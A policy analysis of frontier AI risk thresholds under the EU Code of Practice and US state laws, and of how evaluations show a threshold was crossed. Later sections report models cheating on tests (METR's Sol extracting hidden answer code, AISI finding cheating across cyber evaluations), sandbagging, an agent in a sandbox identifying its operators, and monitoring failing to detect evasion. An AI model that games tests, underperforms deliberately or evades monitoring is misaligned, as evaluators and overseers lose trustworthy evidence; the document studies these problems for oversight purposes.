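In the third draft, from March 2025, only the four risks that are compulsory today were compulsory. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* reports that discrimination had moved to an optional list, alongside risks to privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes and the environment, and risks from child sexual abuse material. Automated AI research was also no longer listed as a separate risk. The final Code covers it under loss of control, which includes models that autonomously create or improve other AI systems.

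Supporters of the change gave at least two reasons, and civil society groups answered both in a joint letter (CDT, 2025). The first reason was that companies could comply more easily if the Code resembled the safety frameworks many of them already had. The groups replied that only one of those frameworks made a serious attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material, so copying them would carry their gaps into the law's main compliance tool. The second reason was that harms to rights arise more in finished systems than in the underlying models, to which the groups replied that these harms arise in both.

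CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) blamed a narrow interpretation of the Act that requires a causal relationship. This interpretation most likely comes from the condition that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. It is a defensible reading of Article 3, but it is hard to reconcile with Recital 110, which explicitly mentions discrimination and privacy.

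The drafters dropped discrimination from the list because of how they read the definition and because they built on what companies were already doing, not because it was hard to measure. Researchers had been testing language models for bias for years, and discrimination is probably easier to test for than loss of control, which stayed on the list.

The final Code partly reversed the demotion. Developers must now consider the formerly optional risks when they identify systemic ones. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the human rights organisation WITNESS, welcomed this version's approach to systemic risk as clearer and more comprehensive. But a risk on the list of examples still counts as systemic only if the developer's own analysis finds that it is.

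### What the Code means by a measurable tier

The European rules require measurement at a later stage, when a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each risk it has identified, the signatory sets its own measurable "systemic risk tiers" based on capabilities, and these must include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It also describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far.

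If measurable tiers aren't suitable for a risk, the company can define another criterion for accepting it, unless it is one of the four specified risks that every developer must consider. For example, a developer that decided its model posed a systemic risk to democratic processes, and that no tier could capture it, could use a different criterion, but it couldn't do this for manipulation. The Code therefore allows something to count as a systemic risk even if nobody can measure it.

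How strict the requirement is depends on the meaning of "measurable", which the chapter's glossary does not define. Companies must use state-of-the-art tests, but they choose the tests and write the tiers. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records that the drafters had already decided against common performance indicators for the Code as a whole. The chapter's final text also lets a company estimate the probability and severity of a harm in words, such as "moderate", and one of its recitals stresses precaution where the scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. Together, these passages suggest that a rough tier would be enough, as long as some test can show whether a model has reached it.

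### OpenAI's tiers, and the ones it left out

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is both the company's framework under Californian law and the public summary of its framework under the European Code. It covers all four of the Code's risks and divides three of them into tiers.

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Help equivalent to public resources, or technical help with known methods of attack | Removes bottlenecks that keep small organisations from scaling up their attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or runs new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
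| CBRN | Little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Meaningful help that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Enables experts to develop highly dangerous new threats, or completes the whole process without human intervention |
| Loss of control | Reliable at multi-step tasks but below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Roughly equal to an expert on long tasks; can reliably evade many kinds of detection | Better than the best experts at most complex projects; monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control |
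| Harmful manipulation | None given | None given | None given |

For weapons and hacking, Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat the "High" and "Critical" thresholds of the *Preparedness Framework*, and Tier 1 describes models below those thresholds.

Loss of control shows the Code's influence more clearly. In April 2025 OpenAI had no thresholds for long-range autonomy, sandbagging or undermining safeguards. A year later it had tiers that cover much of this. OpenAI calls them "exploratory", except for the part about self-improvement, and they will be hard to apply. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably detect whether a model is evading control, so a company can't rely on detecting evasion to confirm that a model has reached the tier. But outsiders can now read and criticise the tiers and compare later models against them.

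OpenAI gives two reasons for not doing the same for manipulation. It describes its approach as exploratory because the field is so new. It also argues that many of the risks, such as influence operations, "are best addressed through system level mitigations", like monitoring after deployment, rather than by testing a model before release.

The newness of the field can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI wrote exploratory tiers for loss of control and Google DeepMind set a threshold for manipulation before its tests were mature.

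The argument about monitoring is better. The damage from an influence operation depends on how many accounts it runs, which platforms carry its messages and whether people already distrust the news. These factors can show up in the developer's records of actual use, but not in a test where a model persuades one volunteer. The records may also reveal a campaign that no test anticipated. For this kind of manipulation, a tier based on what the model can do might be a poor measure of the danger.

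However, the Code defines manipulation more broadly than influence operations. Its definition covers distorting people's beliefs as well as their behaviour, targeting high-stakes decision-makers, and influencing people through long conversations in which they can't reasonably detect it. OpenAI's definition mentions only behaviour, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Monitoring suits those examples because campaigns leave patterns across many accounts. It is much less suited to a model that gradually misleads one minister over several weeks, where the model's persuasive ability matters most and a test before release could be informative. Monitoring also requires the developer to see how people use the model, which it can't do once someone else is running a copy of the weights.

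The Code requires both tiers and monitoring after release for all four risks. It makes an exception for risks that tiers don't suit, and OpenAI's reasoning would fit that exception, but it doesn't apply to specified risks such as manipulation. OpenAI says it currently estimates severity and probability for the other three risks, which implies that it doesn't yet do so for manipulation, although the Code would accept a rating in words.

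OpenAI may still be keeping its commitments, because the public document is a summary and the Code allows companies to leave out sensitive material. OpenAI must give the AI Office the full version, which may contain more. The public passage on manipulation says that "this risk tier is subject to further research", as though a tier exists, but it doesn't describe one. If the full version has none either, OpenAI is missing a tier that the Code plainly requires.

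The weapons tiers have a smaller gap. The Code's category includes nuclear and radiological weapons, but OpenAI's Tiers 2 and 3 describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI repeats its argument about classified knowledge. The Code seems to allow for this difficulty, since its examples of evaluation methods include "proxy evaluations for classified materials", meaning tests that use substitutes for the secret material. OpenAI may have good reasons to doubt such tests, but its framework doesn't discuss them.

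The cyber tiers have a different problem, which arose only after May. In September 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" in cybersecurity, a level defined in almost the same words as Tier 3. If Astra is therefore at Tier 3, it has reached every published cyber tier, but the Code requires one that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI would have to add a fourth tier and decide what hacking abilities would make a model more dangerous than Astra.

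The demand for measurable tiers led OpenAI to define levels for a danger that had previously lacked most of them. For manipulation, where OpenAI doubts that pre-release tests are the right tool, it has so far written only a heading with nothing under it. Regulators could insist on a tier, but a hastily written one might measure persuasion in a laboratory and miss the campaigns that worry OpenAI. A better rule might let a company define a tier by what its monitoring finds, such as the number or success of campaigns that use its model. The Code allows such metrics only in addition to capabilities.

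### California's definition, clause by clause

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines "catastrophic risk" by its outcome, and a risk must satisfy every one of the definition's several parts. The law covers "frontier models", those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is ten times the European threshold. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a framework.

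The risk must be foreseeable and material. The statute sets no minimum probability for either term, so a developer has to judge how likely a disaster must be for the risk to qualify.

The development, storage, use or deployment of the model must "materially contribute" to the harm, but the model needn't be the only or main cause. Because development and storage count, the clause also covers models that a company hasn't released.

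The harm must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. OpenAI's summary of the risks it covers gives "greater than 50 fatalities" as one example of severe harm, without mentioning serious injuries. Both thresholds are far below the *Preparedness Framework*'s figures for severe harm, which start at thousands of casualties.

The harm must arise from a single incident. A cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property can qualify, but a thousand unrelated thefts totaling $2 billion would not. The statute doesn't define where one incident ends and another begins, so it may be unclear whether a campaign of linked attacks over several months counts as one incident.

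The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things:

1. providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that would, if a person did it, be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
3. evading the control of its developer or user.

These routes are narrower than they appear. The cyberattack clause covers a model acting without human oversight, so it may not apply if criminals direct a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network. OpenAI's cyber tiers would cover that case because they include help to human attackers. Manipulation isn't one of the routes, so OpenAI's treatment of it depends on European law.

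Finally, SB 53 excludes three things from its definition of catastrophic risk: lawful activity by the federal government, harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute, and information that people could get in substantially similar form from a public source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). The last exclusion works like a baseline for uplift. The baseline doesn't count what other AI models already provide, so a developer can't excuse its model because a rival's gives the same dangerous answer. This prevents much of the "risk creep" that would occur if the baseline rose with each new model.

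SB 53 doesn't require a risk to be measurable. Large developers describe their own thresholds, which can have several tiers. The statute sets the scale of harm at 50 people harmed or $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't specify how capable a model must be to pose a risk of that harm. One company could set its biology threshold at a model's ability to help novices and another at its ability to help trained scientists, and each could argue that it had complied.

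OpenAI's case suggests how much this freedom matters. The law sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe than OpenAI does, yet the biology tiers in OpenAI's document for California describe the same abilities as before. OpenAI could fairly answer that a model able to help a novice make a known pathogen is dangerous whether the attack kills 60 people or 6,000. But some ways of killing 60 people take much less skill than making a known pathogen, and none of the published tiers is clearly low enough to cover a model that helps only with those.

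### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally defined "critical harm", in the version the legislature passed in June 2025, as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from either weapons of the same four kinds as in California's law or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Unlike California's definition, it didn't list evading control as a separate cause or require the harm to come from a single incident.

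Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the final version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's definition of catastrophic risk. The amendments broadened New York's law by lowering the casualty threshold to more than 50 people and adding evasion of control as a route to harm. But they also added the single-incident rule, which excludes some harms that the earlier text could have covered. The legislature added this rule to match California's law, regardless of whether anyone could measure those harms.

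Illinois's SB 315 takes the same general approach. It defines the danger as mass casualties or very large losses caused in certain listed ways, and leaves developers to set and assess their own thresholds. Its wording appears to be close to California's, so developers can use one framework in several states, but any gap in California's definition is likely to reappear elsewhere.

European law mainly limits systemic risk to risks linked to the most advanced models, and whether a risk can be measured matters only after a company has identified it. The American state laws limit the risks they cover by the size of the harm, how it comes about, and whether it results from a single incident.

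| Law or code | Must the risk be measurable? | Does a list of routes set the boundary? | Must the harm come from a single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | No; the examples are open-ended, but the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Not to count as a risk; measurable tiers are compulsory for the four specified risks | Partly; four risks are compulsory, and companies must look for others | No |
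| California, SB 53 | No; developers define and assess their own thresholds | Yes; three routes | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act (final version) | No; developers define and assess their own thresholds | Yes; closely follows California | Yes |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No; developers define and assess their own thresholds | Yes | Appears to follow California |

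## Can an evaluation show that a threshold has been crossed?

Under both the European code and the American state laws, developers write their own thresholds and then decide from test results whether a model has reached one. They infer from a score that the model has a certain ability, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work, and from that ability that the model makes a severe harm more likely. The threat model already contains the second inference, so the evaluation mainly has to support the first.

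How well a test result supports the claim that a model has crossed a capability threshold depends on how often a model with the ability would get that result, compared with a model without it. Suppose testers ask a model to break into a realistic copy of a company's network. A model with little hacking skill would almost never succeed, so one success is strong evidence of ability. A failure shows less, because a capable model can also fail if testers give it poor tools or too little computing time. Almost any capable model would pass an easy quiz on computer security, but so would many models that couldn't carry out an attack, so only a failure on the quiz would be strong evidence.

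The table gives hypothetical figures for the two tests. In this example, evaluators initially think there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability.

| Test | Models with the ability that pass | Models without it that pass | Chance of ability after a pass | Chance of ability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic task | 40% | 1% | 98% | 38% |
| Easy quiz | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |

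As models improve, they pass the quizzes, so developers can no longer be reassured by a low score. They then need realistic tasks, where success is convincing evidence that a model has the capability, but failure leaves a good deal of doubt about whether it lacks it.

### Cyberattacks

Realistic tests are easiest to build in cybersecurity, because a simulated network can run the same software as a real one and a successful attack on it harms nobody. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. Its simpler tests are "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Its harder tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model must chain many steps. AISI runs its tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety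 filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a range called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

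Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and a gap as large as the one between 3 and 6 successes would arise by chance more than a third of the time even if the two versions were equally good. But this imprecision matters little for a threshold, because a threshold depends on whether the model can carry out the attack at all, and an attacker who fails can often try again.

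Sample size matters more when every attempt fails. A model that succeeds on average once in five tries would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time.

A model's failure on an evaluation may not hold for a later version, even one tested within weeks, as results from AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", show. The range simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete it, but AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show a lack of skill with such systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. Within weeks, the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

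Successful attacks in AISI's ranges are also limited evidence, because the attacker already has access to the network, nobody is defending it, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself once it has access, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. OpenAI's "High" threshold gives the example of automating whole operations against *reasonably well-defended* targets. AISI's result is good evidence that the model can automate such operations, but almost no evidence that it can do so against targets with those defences. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* (2026) makes the general point that tests in synthetic environments give a limited understanding of real-world use.

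Some evaluators now use more realistic targets. Irregular, a commercial firm that worked with OpenAI, tests models on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 such challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system, which let Astra run its own code on the server. These results are much stronger evidence about real systems than results from a simulated range.

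Irregular's results still don't match the wording of OpenAI's "Critical" level, which refers to unknown flaws in many *hardened* critical systems. Astra solved none of Irregular's "Elite" challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. For one of the flaws, in a common browser's JavaScript engine, the testers had switched off a protection that would normally contain the damage. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" anyway. The rating may well be right, since OpenAI had other evidence and a model can also meet the definition through new kinds of attack, but Irregular's results alone wouldn't establish it.

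Irregular's scores also show that it is hard to predict which tasks will be difficult for a model. Irregular had sorted its challenges by predicted difficulty, but Astra solved 30% of the "Medium" challenges and 39% of the "Hard" ones, and Sol also did slightly better on the harder group. An evaluator who stopped testing once a model did poorly on the medium tasks could miss abilities that only the hard ones reveal.

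AISI has a different problem with its shorter tasks, which are now almost too easy for the best models. It uses them to track how long a task models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), compared with 100 million on its ranges. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time despite the limit. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate the task length.

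AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do, and keeps it so that results stay comparable over the years. That is sensible for tracking a trend, but a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold needs a test that gives the model every advantage an attacker might give it. Scores published to track trends can mislead people who use them for that decision. AISI is now building ranges with active defenders, which would let the tests measure higher levels of capability and bring them closer to what OpenAI's threshold describes.

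### A trial of novices in a laboratory

Volunteers can't ethically practise on a dangerous pathogen, so biological tests have to use a substitute. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that came about as close to the real task as an ethical experiment can. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and spent eight weeks in a fully equipped lab, attempting five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The stand-in virus carried the gene for a fluorescent protein. A random half of the participants could use the internet but no AI tools. The others could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that detect dangerous requests. Staff gave safety training but did not teach the techniques.

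The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Nine successes in total are too few for this comparison to be very informative. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled results from all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after the trial. They estimated that access to AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

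No company's framework gives a number for uplift, but suppose one set its threshold at making novices at least twice as likely to succeed at a typical task. The trial couldn't show whether the models had crossed it. A ratio of 1 would mean the models make no difference, and the trial's interval runs from 0.74, which would mean they lower a novice's chances, to 2.62, which is well past the threshold. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the interval implies about a one-in-eight chance that the true figure is above two. Hong and colleagues' separate estimate for the whole core sequence, 1.32 with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, has the same problem.

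A larger trial could settle the matter, but it would have to be very large. Suppose AI access doubles the share of novices who complete the core sequence, from 5% to 10%. The standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level in a two-sided test, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With rates of 0.05 and 0.10, this gives 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430. The trial would need some 860 people, more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues had, each working in a laboratory for weeks. A one-sided test, the kind they used, would reduce this to about 340 per group.

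The researchers planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, while specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It therefore doesn't prove that AI fails to help novices, though it makes a very large effect unlikely, at least for those models and users.

There were also some signs that AI helped. Participants with AI more often succeeded at growing cells, 69% to 55%, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They had also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Measuring partial progress makes a smaller trial more informative, but it is a less direct measure of the danger, because a novice can get further through the procedure and still fail to make a virus.

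Even a precise result might not measure the risk that a threshold describes. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Two fifths of the people with AI access never uploaded an image to the models, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A determined attacker might learn to use the models better, which suggests that the trial understates the danger. But participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they could do the steps separately instead of as one continuous project. This suggests that the trial overstates what novices could achieve alone.

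Trials also take so long that newer models can appear before the results do. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while the trial was still running, and the results came out six months after it ended. Anthropic had the same problem with a wet-lab trial that it supported but doesn't name. The results were ambiguous, especially because stronger models had appeared by the time the work was complete. The company describes biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But those passes aren't strong evidence that the risk is high, and the company has no realistic task that gives a clear answer.

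### Which result counts?

Evaluators can at least decide in advance what would count as crossing a threshold. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) did this at Amazon in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They specified who counts as a non-expert (in biology, someone who has taken at least one relevant college course but hasn't completed a degree in the field), which stages of an attack the study would cover, and a minimum scale of 100 casualties. Participants wrote attack plans with a search engine, with the model, or first without the model and then with it. This separates help in creating a plan from help in improving one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group each came from.

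The model-assisted plans sometimes earned ratings equivalent to an expert's instructions, and by one measure this happened across the domains. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift, meaning a significant improvement over public tools, only for radiological weapons. Good instructions add little if people could have worked out an equally good plan from a web search. A company whose threshold referred to expert-level instructions might therefore conclude that its model had crossed the threshold in several domains, while a company whose threshold referred to uplift would find that it had crossed in only one, and neither would be mistaken.

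Amazon confirmed uplift only for radiological weapons, a domain where OpenAI has had no threshold since it stopped tracking it in 2025. The two companies' standards differ because OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of casualties, which a radiological attack might not reach. The study also graded written plans using experts' estimates of whether they would work, so it is less direct evidence of real ability than Hong and colleagues' trial.

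### Eleven hours or 270

For autonomous work, even the basic measurement can fail. METR summarises a model's ability at software tasks as a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

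METR got three very different results, depending on how it scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is about five and a half years of full-time work. None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting cheating attempts as failures can understate its ability. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, though finding a way around a test is also a skill that matters for loss of control. Leaving them out removes several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't consider any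 of the figures robust.

METR still had to judge whether the model could be dangerous. It concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models. The conclusion is plausible, but the argument from the trend assumes that Sol follows it, which is one of the things testing is meant to check.

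METR discloses that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI had to approve the post. It says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A fully independent evaluator would still have had the same three numbers.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Other models have cheated too. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that Sol stood out for searching the internet for solutions. Cheating raises the pass rate of models that lack the ability being tested. In the hypothetical table above, if 20% of incapable models could pass the realistic task by cheating, instead of 1%, a model that passed would have only a 67% chance of having the ability, down from 98%. Evaluators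 can correct for some of this by reading the record of what the model did, as METR did with Sol.

Sandbagging has the opposite effect. If a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, capable models pass less often, so a failure is even weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability. Sandbagging is harder to detect, because a deliberate failure can look like a genuine one. In December 2025, AISI ran an exercise comparing ten methods for detecting it.

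Models can learn a lot about their test environments. In April 2026, AISI described placing OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software safely). Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, identified one of the human operators, and pieced together when AISI had done some of its research. METR also observed Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. These findings show that models can recognise a test environment, but they don't measure how much this lowers scores on the tests that developers use for thresholds.

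METR found Sol's obvious misconduct somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse tendencies too. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could be either safer or better at hiding its misconduct. METR argues that traditional testing before release can't distinguish these possibilities, because doing so requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

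### When a developer cannot rule a threshold out

Developers have responded to these problems by acting before they are sure that a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic did so with its precautionary safeguards, and OpenAI with its pause over Astra in August 2026.

Under the hypothetical twofold threshold, if a developer must act only when the evidence proves uplift of at least two, the wet-lab trial doesn't trigger the safeguards, because its interval starts at 0.74. If the developer must act unless the evidence rules out such uplift, the same trial does trigger them, because the interval extends to 2.62. So crossing a threshold with the same wording means that the model has the ability under the first rule, but that the developer can't show the model lacks it under the second.

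The second rule is usually better for deciding on safeguards. Evaluations tend to underestimate a model's abilities, so a developer that waits for proof might not act until after an attack. The precaution can also be affordable. Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, into effect for relevant models in May 2025, and says it could do so at reasonable cost. The rule also gives developers a reason to improve their tests, since a better test might show that a model doesn't need the safeguards.

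The rule works less well as a warning. Governments have a much weaker reason to act when a company says it can't rule out that its model could help a novice make a weapon than when it says the model can, as Anthropic found. The rule also stops distinguishing between models once a company can't rule out an ability, because the company will rarely be able to rule it out in a stronger successor. A model just inside the zone of ambiguity then gets the same label as one far beyond it.

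A false alarm also has more serious consequences at each higher level. At OpenAI's "High" level, it means unnecessary filters and security, while at "Critical" it might mean halting development. The more serious the consequences, the stronger a company's incentive to decide that it has ruled the danger out.

Nobody can rule out an ability with complete certainty, so the conclusion depends on how much doubt is acceptable. METR's measurement for Sol might mean 11 hours or more than 270, so METR could have said that it couldn't rule out the "Critical" level. Instead, it used the trend to reach a firmer conclusion. OpenAI, judging a different model in a different domain, based its decision on its doubts. Both decisions may have been correct, but neither organisation applied a published standard of proof. A developer could publish one, such as a rule that a threshold counts as crossed unless the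 upper end of a 95% interval falls below it. Outsiders could then check whether the developer had followed its own rule, although they would still have to trust its tests.

### What public benchmarks cover

Outsiders who run their own checks mostly rely on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that anyone can give to a model. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well six benchmarks cover the risks in the EU's Code of Practice. They compared an AI model's labels with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions, then used the model to sort 194,955 questions by the abilities and tendencies each one tests. They then linked these abilities and tendencies to the Code's four specified risks.

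| Specified risk | Share of questions linked to it | Questions on the abilities most central to it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31 on offensive hacking |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

The figure for manipulation is misleading because almost all of those questions test whether a model states falsehoods or shows social bias. Prandi and colleagues count these as components of manipulation, but a model can get a history question wrong without manipulating anyone. Only about a third of one per cent of the questions test manipulation itself.

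The zeros for loss of control need just as much care, because they apply only to these six benchmarks, which mostly test general knowledge, reasoning and bias. Prandi and colleagues chose five that large developers report and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, that didn't appear in the developers' documents. They left out a biosecurity test that their own survey found at OpenAI and Anthropic, and AISI had released RepliBench, a benchmark for self-replication, in the spring of 2025. Their results show that the standard scores in a company's announcement are poor evidence about the Code's risks, but they don't show that nobody tests for those risks.

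A successor study uses more suitable material. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 19 public benchmarks under the same four risks and ran 1,188 items from them on 18 models. They reworded each item in several ways and placed it in a simulated workplace. Counting only a model's worst result on each item, instead of its average, lowered scores by 14 to 37 points out of 100. The lower figure is often more relevant for misuse, because an attacker can reword a request until one version works.

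A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, but Emmerson and colleagues describe their basic score as a measure of a model's propensity for harm. A model that reliably refuses to help with weapons can therefore earn a good grade regardless of its capabilities. Users of their dashboard can include capability in the grade, but that figure comes from a general intelligence index, not from a test of skill with weapons or hacking.

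Benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools as well as answer questions, have similar limits. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that these benchmarks together cover a broad range of risks but can rank the same models in contradictory orders. Of the 40 behavioural benchmarks it classifies, 34 run in sandboxes. Several also report that some agents carry out actions they recognise as unsafe, so a model's ability to identify dangerous actions is poor evidence that it will avoid them.

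## Which catastrophic pathways fall outside the thresholds?

Evaluators mostly test one model at a time for what it, or a person using it, could do in biology, hacking and autonomous work. Catastrophe could also come from the combined effects of many ordinary systems, or from how companies, voters and governments react to them, even if no single model would cause alarm in such a test.

Five conditions can keep a route like this outside the thresholds in company frameworks and laws:

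- Nobody can test for it in a single model, so it fails OpenAI's measurability criterion.
- The harm doesn't come from a single incident, as the Californian law and the final New York law require.
- The ability isn't net new, because people could already cause the same harm with older tools.
- No particular actor is responsible. The threat models behind most thresholds feature an attacker, or a model acting on its own.
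- The harm arises only after deployment, from how people use a model, while developers do most of their threshold testing before release.

The lack of a test for a single model is the only condition that is purely a measurement problem. The others reflect how people wrote the rules or how the harm comes about.

### Many small harms before a collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. In a decisive catastrophe, one extremely capable system causes an abrupt, worldwide disaster, for example by seizing resources in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions, each limited to some part of society. These disruptions interact and leave society less able to correct itself, until a shock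 it could once have survived causes a collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people so divided and distrustful that the authorities struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

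Existing thresholds cover part of this scenario. The final attack depends on hacking, which OpenAI and others already track, and people also use AI to design pathogens. If the thresholds and safeguards worked, the blackout might never happen. But a society that fragile could collapse after some other shock, such as a banking crisis. No capability threshold measures fragility, and each system that contributed to the collapse might have passed its own tests.

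It is much less clear how likely such a collapse would be to last. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread fast, but weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because the world economy recovered.

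### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route that needs no final shock. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people to work, pay taxes and make decisions. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, so neither can ignore people's interests for long.

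AI could weaken this dependence in steps:

1. AI systems become cheaper or better than people at most work, and companies that insist on close human oversight lose to those that don't.
2. Less money goes to workers, so people have less influence as consumers over what the economy produces.
3. Governments raise more of their revenue from AI and use it to run more of their administration. They then have less reason to listen to citizens, much like oil-rich states that don't need to tax their people.
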